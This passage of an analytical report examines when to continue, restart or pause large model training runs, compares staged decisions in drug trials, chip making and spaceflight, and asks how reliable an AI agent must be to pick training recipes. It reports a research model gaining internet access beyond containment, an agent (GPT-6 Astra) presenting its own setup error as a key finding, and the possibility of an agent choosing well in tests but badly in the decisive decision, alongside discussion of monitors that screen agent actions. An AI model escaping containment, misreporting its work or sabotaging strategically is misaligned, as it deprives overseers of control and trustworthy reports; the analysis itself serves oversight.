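finish: V − (1 − x)C

restart: W − C

stop: 0

None of them includes xC, the money already spent. Suppose C is 30, V is 20 and W is 40. Restarting is then worth 10 at any point in the run. After a tenth of the run, finishing is worth −7, so the developer should restart. After 80%, finishing is worth 14, so the developer should accept the flawed model. Finishing becomes the better choice two-thirds of the way through, where xC equals W − V, or earlier if restarting would also make the model late.

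So a developer can reasonably finish a model that it would never have started. But it is a mistake to finish just to avoid "wasting" the money already spent, if the remaining training costs more than the model will be worth. A manager who would have to explain an abandoned run has a personal reason to make that mistake. If the chips are on a long contract, the developer pays for them either way, so C should be the value of what else they could do.

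### How SmolLM3 lost a trillion tokens

SmolLM3's loss curve looked normal, but its benchmark scores were lower than Hugging Face expected. The team had kept checkpoints from SmolLM2, so it could compare the two models at similar points in training. With 3 billion parameters to SmolLM2's 1.7 billion, SmolLM3 should have been clearly ahead, but it was scoring about the same and leveling off at similar points.

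The cause was a fault in tensor parallelism, a method of splitting each layer's parameters between chips. Each chip should fill its part with different random starting values. The software gave the chips the same random seed, so the parts started as copies of each other, and half of the model's parameters were not properly initialized. The model could still learn, so the loss fell smoothly. Comparing the loss with a forecast from a scaling ladder might have shown that it was too high.

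Hugging Face restarted training after 1 trillion tokens, about 9% of the planned 11 trillion. Continuing would probably have produced a model no better than SmolLM2 for almost twice the training cost. Restarting meant repeating only 1 trillion tokens of training, so the choice was fairly easy, though it would have been much harder at 8 trillion.

At the main run's average speed, training on the lost tokens took about 25,000 chip-hours. Hugging Face's budget lists 46,080 chip-hours for the restart and debugging together, so finding the fault probably took nearly as much compute as the training it spoiled. A short test of the small models with the same splitting method could have exposed the fault beforehand. Hugging Face advises anyone comparing a new model with someone else's open model to ask its developers for intermediate checkpoints, which make this kind of comparison possible.

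### Loss spikes from OPT-175B to Beam

Developers of early large models spent much of their time on repairs. Meta published the logbook for OPT-175B, a model it trained on 992 chips over about two months around the end of 2021. Susan Zhang and colleagues reported at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, mostly because machines failed. That is about one stop per 14,000 chip-hours, more than twice Beam's rate.

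The loss also diverged several times. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, so the final schedule has several unplanned drops. They chose checkpoints where the numbers inside the network were still in a healthy range and would then shrink instead of growing without limit. They also tried a simpler optimizer partway through, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

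Google's 2022 PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, had about 20 loss spikes during training that its smaller versions did not have. Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues restarted training from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not return. Late in training, 500 batches came to about 2 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of the total.

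Chowdhery and colleagues tested whether bad data caused the spikes by training on the same batches from a different checkpoint. No spike appeared, so the spikes came from a combination of particular data and a particular state of the model. Cleaning the data or testing it on a small model would therefore not have prevented them.

Later reports describe much more stable training. DeepSeek reported no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks while pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, though this doesn't rule out spikes from which training recovered. Moonshot reported no spikes while training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Reflection attributes Beam's interruptions mainly to problems with power, chips, network links, storage and software.

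Much of the repair work is now done in advance, through the model's design. Beam's layers rescale their inputs and outputs so that the numbers passing through the network can't grow without limit, and they add their results to a running total kept in higher precision. Reflection also found that the assignment of tokens to experts could become unstable late in training, so it now gradually reduces the size of the adjustments that keep the experts balanced. However, these successes come from runs that finished, and Hugging Face still considers instability more common at scale and not fully understood.

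### OpenAI's pauses

A developer may also hold back a technically healthy run because it doubts it can train the model safely. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: a security incident in July and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest risk level for hacking ability. The company used the time to isolate its training environments and extend its monitoring.

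OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Meanwhile, it trained and tested models at smaller scale to look for evidence that they behaved as intended. This resembles a scaling ladder on which the developer measures behavior instead of loss. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on August 28 but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

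A pause delays a run but loses little finished training, because the developer can resume from a checkpoint. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a sum. If a run the size of Beam's reinforcement learning left its 10,500 chips idle for two weeks, the cost would be about $18 million to $41 million, though OpenAI could presumably use many of its chips for something else.

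The new monitoring is a continuing overhead, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the inference compute it covers. In a run like Beam's, where inference took about four-fifths of the hardware, that would mean roughly 16% more hardware. OpenAI also adopted a rule that if the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This can cause unnecessary pauses, but it reduces the risk of letting a real breach continue.

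In September OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the suspension covered training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. Training resumed on October 1, after OpenAI had tested its defenses and fixed the flaws it found, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI judged, as SmolLM3's developers had, that repairing the systems around the model was not enough, so it did not resume the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment training.

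Outsiders disagreed about how much the August measures meant. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some work but neither was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

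### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to better protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

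Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the rates of progress used earlier for failed runs, rivals' effective compute would grow by about 17% in that time. Anthropic should lose less ground than that, because its research continues and the delayed run can include what it learns in the meantime.

That is also the main reason critics think the delay will do little for safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland estimated that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic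 kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Amodei and Lifland are estimating different things, so both could be right. A delay can reduce a company's lead over rivals without much changing when powerful AI arrives. It can still make the delayed run safer if the security and alignment work succeeds.

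Commenters on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) discussed whether the delay was real. One supporter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. He thought that stopping alone would be a bad bet if less careful companies carried on. Another commenter, Archimedes, suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have turned to post-training anyway. Jacob Young replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception.

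The suspicion is hard for outsiders to check because it depends on when Anthropic would otherwise have launched. If a recipe and a cluster were ready in November, postponing the run was a real sacrifice. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and they might be able to find out.

It is also unclear what would count as ready in January, because Amodei's announcement gives goals for the delay but no measurable threshold for ending it. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company that applies the break-even rule to such a launch may also set its threshold too low, since much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people.

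## Staged decisions in drug trials, chip manufacture and spaceflight

Drug companies, chip designers and space agencies also commit large sums based on cheaper tests. They divide a project into stages and set conditions for moving from one to the next. They have figures on how often projects fail after meeting those conditions, but nobody has such figures for flagship training runs.

### Drug trials

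A drug company first tests a candidate on cells and animals. In the United States it then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to block human trials. An ethics committee must also approve each trial. Between phases, the company itself usually decides whether to go on. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, calculated these rates for 2011 to 2020:

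| Stage | What the company must show | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | The drug is safe enough, usually in a few healthy volunteers | 52% |
| Phase II | It seems to work in patients, at a known dose | 29% |
| Phase III | Its benefits outweigh its harms in a larger group | 58% |
| Regulator's review | The evidence as a whole supports approval | 91% |

Multiplying the four rates gives a candidate a 7.9% chance of reaching patients. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* puts the share at about 10% and attributes roughly three-quarters of development costs to failures. For cell and gene therapies, *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* uses MIT estimates that give a 16.0% chance of approval from Phase II and 44.1% from Phase III. The ratio of the two implies that 36% of therapies in Phase II advance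 to Phase III.

Phase II has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. Better results in Phase I don't necessarily lead to better results in Phase II. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, molecules discovered with AI pass Phase I nearly 90% of the time, compared with 40% to 65% for earlier drugs, but they pass Phase II only about 40% of the time, no better than average. One explanation for the high Phase I rate is that most of these molecules act on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. Similarly, a change to a training recipe can pass every stability check on small models and still fail to improve the flagship run.

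### When the measurement improves and the patient does not

Many trials measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure or tumor size, because waiting to see who lives longer takes years. A drug's total effect on the outcome that matters is then roughly

ab + d

where a is the drug's effect on the surrogate, b is the surrogate's effect on the outcome, and d is everything the drug does by other routes. The trial measures a. Earlier studies of patients give some idea of b, but they reveal nothing about d for a new drug.

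After a heart attack, people with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives, using only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. In 2006 Pfizer stopped a trial of torcetrapib, which raised "good" cholesterol by 72%, after 93 deaths among patients taking it and 59 in the comparison group.

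Validation loss is a surrogate too, and training data that resembles the validation text can lower it without making the model more capable.

### Rules for stopping early

Independent monitoring boards recommended stopping both trials. These boards are made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug. They see the results for each group while the trial is running, which the company's staff normally don't. The boards only give advice, but a company would find it hard to ignore.

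Boards usually agree on stopping rules before they see any data, because repeated checks produce false alarms. Suppose a board checks a worthless drug five times and stops whenever the difference between groups exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the usual 5% threshold. It will wrongly find a difference in about 14% of trials. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a stricter rule in 1979. For five evenly spaced checks, the threshold at check k is

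2.04 × √(5/k)

or 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04 standard errors. This keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5%, and only an enormous difference can stop the trial at the first check. Boards may also use futility rules, which stop a trial that has become very unlikely to succeed.

A developer that watches two training runs and stops as soon as one is clearly ahead has the same problem with false alarms. For a flagship run, it could write a futility rule such as "stop and investigate if the loss stays 1% above the forecast for 100 billion tokens". No developer appears to have published such a rule.

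### Chips

Chip designers describe a chip in code and test that code first in a simulator, then in an emulator, which imitates the chip much faster using reprogrammable hardware. In round numbers, a simulator might run a large design at 1,000 clock cycles per second and an emulator at a million. One second of work by a 2-gigahertz chip would then take 23 days to simulate and 33 minutes to emulate. Before the chip is made, designers can therefore test only a short run of the software it will use for years.

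A chip company commits to manufacture at tape-out, when it sends the finished layout to the factory. The factory can refuse a layout that breaks its manufacturing rules, but only the company judges whether the chip will do its job. If the chip doesn't, the company needs new masks, the stencils that print the circuit. Industry estimates put the cost of a full set at the most advanced factories in the tens of millions of dollars, and the new chips take months to arrive. Engineers can sometimes fix a small error by changing only the wiring layers, which takes fewer new masks.

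Most companies need that second attempt. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on chips said their first version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024, which was already the lowest figure in two decades. The survey included 320 such respondents, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. But many of them work on processors and AI accelerators, which are especially complex, and Siemens EDA sells the software that companies use to find design errors. The company doesn't claim to know what caused the fall.

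Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that a product can fail even when every block of its chip is correct and its software starts up in an emulator, because hardware, software and power use affect one another under real conditions. Changes to a training recipe can similarly pass when tested one at a time but fail when combined.

Taping out can be the right decision even at a 5% success rate, because the first chips run about a million times faster than the simulator and so are also the best available test. If a revision costs less than many more months of simulation, the company should tape out while it still expects to find errors.

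### NASA's decision points

NASA (2024) separates the phases of a project by key decision points:

| Point | What the project must show |
|---|---|
| A | The mission concept is feasible and meets a need |
| B | The overall design is credible and likely to fit the available resources |
| C | The preliminary design meets its requirements, with a complete budget and schedule |
| D | The detailed design is ready for assembly and testing |
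| E | The spacecraft, ground systems and staff are ready for launch |
| F | The project is ready to shut down and dispose of its equipment |

NASA's associate administrator decides whether crewed missions and projects costing over $2 billion are ready to proceed, and the head of the relevant directorate decides for the rest. Before most of these decisions, a review board from outside the project assesses it under strict rules on conflicts of interest. Engineers who disagree with the project manager can appeal to higher management through a formal dissent process. NASA Goddard's *7120.5D* explains that the agency introduced the decision points after criticism from outside reviewers, to force managers to decide consciously whether a project was ready.

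At point C, NASA normally sets a large project's budget and schedule so that it has a 70% chance of meeting both. Even if the estimates are right, three projects in ten will miss at least one. AI developers rarely attach a probability like this to a forecast for a flagship run.

Just before launch, a flight readiness review covers the vehicle, ground systems, staff and procedures. During the countdown, controllers apply launch commit criteria, which are written limits on conditions such as wind, temperature and equipment readings. NASA flew the space shuttle 135 times after such reviews, and two of those flights ended in the loss of the shuttle and its crew.

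### Challenger

The first was Challenger, in January 1986. The evening before launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that the rubber seals in the boosters' joints might fail in the cold. The company recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected strongly, and one complained that Thiokol was trying to invent new launch commit criteria on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers met privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The air temperature the next morning was 36°F. A seal failed, and seven people died.

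The launch complied with the written criteria, which allowed launches at air temperatures down to 31°F and did not cover the temperature of the joints. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about Thiokol's original recommendation.

It also found that people had misread the evidence by comparing only the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. Including the undamaged flights made the link obvious. Seals were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. AI developers' reports have the opposite gap, since they mostly describe successes.

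### Ariane 5 and a recipe outside its range

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight in June 1996, about 40 seconds into the launch sequence. The fault was in a navigation unit that engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so a number in the unit's software exceeded the largest value it could handle and the unit shut down. Its backup ran identical software and had failed a twentieth of a second earlier. A backup protects against random faults but not against a shared design error, just as repeating a small training run with new seeds doesn't correct for the effects of scale.

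The function that failed had no use after liftoff on Ariane 5, but engineers had kept it because it worked on Ariane 4. They had identified seven values that might overflow and protected four, partly to limit the computer's workload. Nobody tested the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory, and the project had dropped a plan to include the real unit in full flight simulations. After the accident, a simulation with that trajectory reproduced the failure. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) acknowledged that the tests were "not sufficiently representative".

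Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, made a similar assumption with a 32-billion-parameter model. Its recipe had been stable at 8 billion parameters, and a trial run at 70 billion had also been stable, so the team left out QK-norm, a step that keeps attention scores from growing too large. The 32-billion model's loss spiked repeatedly, and after 2.7 trillion tokens the team could no longer control it. Limiting the updates, rebuilding the optimizer's records and switching optimizers all failed. Unlike Ariane 5, which could not be repaired in flight, the model could be changed partway through training, so the team added QK-norm and continued from the existing weights. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

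### How far the comparison holds

The fields differ most in what happens after the last big commitment:

| Commitment | Who outside the team can say no | Failures afterwards | A second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase III trial | Regulator, ethics committee | 42% don't reach the regulator's review | Years |
| Tape-out | Factory, on manufacturing rules only | About 95% need a revision | Months and new masks |
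| Shuttle launch | NASA officials outside the project | 2 of 135 flights | A new vehicle |
| Flagship run | Usually nobody | Unknown | Weeks, or less from a checkpoint |

These rates don't show which field decides best. Under the break-even rule, an organization should demand near certainty when failure kills a crew, and much less certainty when failure only requires a new set of masks. A flagship training run is more like a chip than a crewed rocket, because the developer can often repair it.

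Drug trials and space projects also run on much longer time scales than model training. Phase II and Phase III together typically take 6.7 years, according to *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials*, while all of Beam's training took about eight weeks. NASA officials check whether a project is ready for a major review 30 to 90 days beforehand, an interval longer than Beam's pretraining. A developer that copied the whole process would lose more to delay than it could save on most runs.

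No regulator has to approve a pretraining run before it starts, so a developer under pressure can skip any check it has set itself. But NASA held formal reviews before the Challenger launch and still went ahead. All four fields rely on cheap tests whose link to the final result is uncertain, and the worst surprises come from conditions that the tests left out.

### Which practices AI developers use

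Writing criteria beforehand takes almost no effort, and some developers do it. Reflection sets conditions that changes must meet before a launch, and its engineers can't adopt an update to outside software if the results differ from a stored reference. Marin went further by publishing a forecast before a run of 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of Beam's pretraining compute. The team predicted a loss of 2.252, and the model achieved a lower one (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). A public forecast keeps a team from changing its prediction afterwards, but it doesn't commit the team to stopping if the run goes badly.

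Independent review of the decision to launch is much rarer. The Ariane board wanted people from outside the project to examine the substance of engineers' arguments, not just confirm that someone had done the checks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's rev captains run the final checks on their own launches, which gives them a reason to read a doubtful result favorably. Reflection hired outside firms to test Beam's safety before release, but by then it had spent the compute. Marin did get outside advice on its loss spikes during the run, but some people thought the run was doomed and others thought the spikes were acceptable. No developer is known to give an outsider a vote on a flagship recipe.

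Recording failures would be the most valuable practice to copy. Researchers can calculate success rates for drugs because companies must register most trials, including those that fail. Reflection's staff log every interruption, and the company reported 99 failures in its main reinforcement learning run, 89 of which were resolved automatically. The failures were mostly broken hardware and software, not bad choices of recipe. Marin publishes its bad choices as well. For example, it admitted that questions from a mathematics benchmark had slipped into its training data, and it repeated the last sixth of the run partly for that reason. A company that won't publish its failures could still keep a private record of each recipe change, with the predicted gain, the decision and the result at the next tier.

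## How reliable an agent must be to make these decisions

A developer can hand some of these decisions to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model and tools such as a code editor or a cluster of chips to work through a task by itself. How reliable the agent must be depends on which decisions it makes.

### Four degrees of delegation

An agent can propose experiments, run small ones and interpret the results, recommend what goes into a large run, or commit the compute for that run. The costs in the table use the earlier estimates for Beam.

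| What the agent does | Who acts on it | Direct cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes experiments | A researcher picks which to run | Some of the researcher's time |
| Runs and reads small experiments | The agent, within a budget | $7,000 to $17,000 for a test at 0.5 billion parameters |
| Recommends changes for a large run | A person accepts or rejects them | Part of the flagship run, if the person misses the mistake |
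| Commits the compute | Nobody else | Up to $16 million to $37 million for pretraining, and weeks of time |

A person who approves an agent's recommendations offers little protection if they see only the agent's account of the evidence. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the kind of work that Epoch AI's staff do. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A manager approving thirty such summaries in an afternoon would probably miss the mistake, and the agent would effectively have made the decision.

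### The argument for a high bar

Most bad changes would only make the training recipe slightly less efficient. The argument for demanding near-perfect reliability is based on the few that do much more harm. These can spoil weeks of training, and a delay as long as Orion's lets rivals gain a factor of 2.5 in effective compute.

Errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. Hugging Face found SmolLM3's faulty initialization only after training on a trillion tokens, and if an agent wrongly rejects a good change, the developer may never find out. But some faults move the loss away from its forecast within hours, and the developer can go back to a checkpoint or, as Marin did, repair the model partway through training.

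Another premise is that errors accumulate. Each accepted change becomes part of the baseline for later tests, so an agent that accepts a change which helps only in short runs may then pick other changes that work well with that change. This is less worrying if developers retest changes, as Reflection does in bundles at the next tier. A leave-one-out analysis can then identify a harmful change before the flagship run.

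A developer has few trials from which to learn an agent's error rate, and this premise is the hardest to answer. The developer makes only a few flagship runs a year, and each one tests all the changes together, so a disappointing result doesn't show which change was wrong. The model behind the agent is also often replaced within months, and one model's record may not hold for its successor. Small runs offer many more trials, and a developer can also ask an agent to predict the results of old experiments. But these trials are least informative about errors that appear only near full scale.

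### Thirty changes in one recipe

Suppose that a flagship recipe contains 30 accepted changes and that each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

(1 − e)^30

If e is 2%, this is 0.98^30, or about 55%. An agent that is right 98% of the time would therefore leave at least one mistake in almost half of all recipes. For a 95% chance that all 30 are right, e must be

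1 − 0.95^(1/30) ≈ 0.0017

or 0.17%, which is one wrong change in about 585.

The developer also has to show that the agent is this good. If the agent makes no mistakes in m trials, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below e once (1 − e)^m has fallen to 0.05. That requires

m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3/e

For an error rate of 0.17%, m is about 1,750, as many changes as 58 flagship recipes would contain.

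If a later check catches 90% of the wrong changes before the flagship run, the agent can be wrong ten times as often, or about 1.7% of the time, and about 175 trials are enough. The right target depends on the developer's break-even probability, which is 75% when a failure loses three times what a success gains.

| Chance that all 30 are right | Highest error rate | Trials without a mistake | Highest error rate with the check | Trials with the check |
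|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.95% | 310 | 9.5% | 30 |
| 90% | 0.35% | 850 | 3.5% | 85 |
| 95% | 0.17% | 1,750 | 1.7% | 175 |
| 99% | 0.033% | 8,900 | 0.33% | 890 |

In practice an agent needs a lower error rate than the table shows. One with an error rate of exactly 0.17% has only a 5% chance of getting through 1,750 trials without a mistake. To have an even chance, its error rate would have to be about 0.04%. A single mistake during the test raises the number of trials needed to about 2,800.

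The grading has to be extremely accurate too. If seed noise led the developer to misjudge 1% of the agent's decisions, a perfect agent would appear to make 17 or 18 mistakes in 1,750 trials.

At Beam's ratio of tokens to parameters, 1,750 runs at 0.5 billion active parameters would take about 80% as much compute as Beam's pretraining. A developer that makes hundreds of such runs anyway could record the agent's choice before each result comes in, so these trials would add little compute. Trials closer to flagship size would take much more. Even 175 runs at 6 billion parameters would take more than eleven times the compute of Beam's pretraining.

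### Related errors and unequal harm

An agent that misunderstands something, such as how a gain fades in longer training, may get every related change wrong. Suppose it is wrong 0.5% of the time on nine recipes out of ten and 15.5% of the time on the tenth. Its average error rate is still 2%, but 77% of its recipes are free of mistakes, compared with 55% if the errors were spread evenly. The recipes with the higher error rate average between four and five mistakes each.

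Related errors also make trials less informative. By Clemen and Winkler's formula for related tests, 1,750 trials whose errors have a correlation of only 0.01 are as informative as about 95 independent ones. The later check can also catch fewer errors, because a second agent built on the same model may miss the same ones as the first. If the check caught half of the errors instead of 90%, the agent's error rate would have to be 0.34% or lower, which takes about 875 trials to show.

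Requiring every change in a recipe to be right would be too strict, because most errors do far less harm than the worst ones. Suppose that 95% of wrong changes each waste 2% of the flagship run's compute and the other 5% ruin the run. If an agent gets 2% of changes wrong, a recipe of 30 changes contains 0.6 wrong ones on average. The expected loss is then about 4% of the run, with about 1% from minor errors and 3% from ruinous ones. Microsoft AI's third recipe was 1.4 times as compute-efficient as its second, so a developer might accept that loss in return for a similar round of improvements.

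Even the strict standard may be too lax for ruinous errors. To keep the chance of one below 1% per run, fewer than about 1 in 3,000 accepted changes can be ruinous, and showing this takes about 9,000 trials. Developers are unlikely to have that many trials for a single model, so they would have to limit the damage instead, with stability tests, alarms, frequent checkpoints and a cap on the compute an agent may commit.

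The discussion so far assumes that errors are accidental. An agent with its own aims could choose well in every trial and badly in the one decision that mattered to it, so a clean record would be little evidence against that possibility. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that because researchers are uncertain about alignment, they must avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and develops its own successor, without human oversight. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the company has not reached that point. Letting an agent commit to a flagship run without approval would be a large step toward it.

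### The argument for a lower bar

People make these mistakes too. Human researchers wrote the 2020 scaling rule that led developers to train oversized models, and Marin's team left out the step that would have kept its model stable. Nobody has measured how often experienced staff accept a wrong change, but it is almost certainly more than 0.17% of the time. If a developer's staff were wrong 5% of the time, holding agents to 0.17% would mean rejecting some that make fewer mistakes than the staff do.

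Agents may already be competitive with human researchers on some choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test in which Claude's choice of the next research step was at least as good as a human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Even so, an agent that beats a person might do better still with a person checking it, and whether the check is worthwhile depends on its cost. A test at 0.5 billion active parameters takes about a day on 64 chips. If those chips sit idle for 16 hours overnight until someone approves the test, the delay costs $5,000 to $12,000, or about 70% of the cost of the test. A full day's review before a run like Beam's would cost at most $0.7 million to $1.7 million in idle chips, less than 5% of the cost of pretraining. Counting only chips, the review pays for itself if it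 lowers the chance of losing the whole run by five percentage points, or by less if the chips can do other work during the review. A developer therefore has good reason to let an agent run small tests without approval long before letting it do the same with a flagship run.

Slow approval holds a project back more as the rest of the work speeds up. If approval takes a tenth of a project's time and agents come to do everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 19% as long as before, and approval takes up more than half of that time. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, similarly argues that faster coding brings limited gains if the other steps are a strict bottleneck, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

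Developers can also delegate decisions early when the decisions are easy to undo. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch AI now partly automates its basic charts, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. That is reliable enough for charts, since a person can spot a bad one at a glance and ask for another. Similarly, a developer might let an agent pause flagship runs before letting it start them, because an unnecessary restart wastes only about an hour.

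### What developers delegate now

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of this work at the company in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that the AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

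IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. This is broader evidence than the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which METR considered weak, partly because the sample was small. But the ratings still come from Claude, so they would be more convincing if people also rated a sample of the tasks.

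The 26% is the share of work Claude leads, and it doesn't measure how much depends on that work. If all 15,000 tasks counted equally, the decision to launch a flagship run would be less than 0.01% of the total, so Claude could lead nearly everything else while people kept that decision. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the step from collaborating to leading as AI making more consequential decisions, such as the direction of research. Some of the 26% may involve such decisions, but the overall share doesn't separate them from routine work.

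Anthropic also monitors what its agents do. According to IT之家, one system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent actions in August before they took effect. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and about 50 of those reach a person. These systems look mainly for dangerous behavior and may miss an agent that misreads an ablation, so they can't replace the check in the arithmetic above.

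METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside examination. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

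METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Choosing a flagship recipe is presumably one of those parts, so this is the most direct evidence against letting an agent commit the compute now. But researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

Agents that only write code and run small experiments could double the pace, so a doubling does not show that people have handed over the large decisions. METR gave no figures for individual stages of training, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Choosing a flagship recipe is not such a task, because there is no known best recipe to check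 the choice against.

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold based on the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. A company could cross it while people still approved every large run.

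*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This suggests that human approval is not yet slowing Anthropic down much, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Epoch AI's tests better show how agents go wrong. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. A month earlier, Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that involve judgment. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Epoch AI's work is not model training, but choosing a flagship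 recipe also takes judgment. An agent that mistakes a flaw in its own setup for a finding, as GPT-6 Astra did, could misread an ablation in the same way. The later check should therefore come from people or a larger experiment, not the agent that made the proposal.

None of these studies compares an agent's recommendations for a large run with what the staff decided and how the run turned out. Anthropic's outside evaluators could ask how often staff overrule Claude's recommendations on these runs, and how often the staff are right when they do.

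## Testing whether models can predict the results of experiments

A developer can test an agent's judgment with retrospective prediction tasks, in which the agent must predict the results of finished experiments without seeing their outcomes. Each question takes one call to the model instead of a training run, so a developer with good records could ask thousands.

### What the model sees and how to score it

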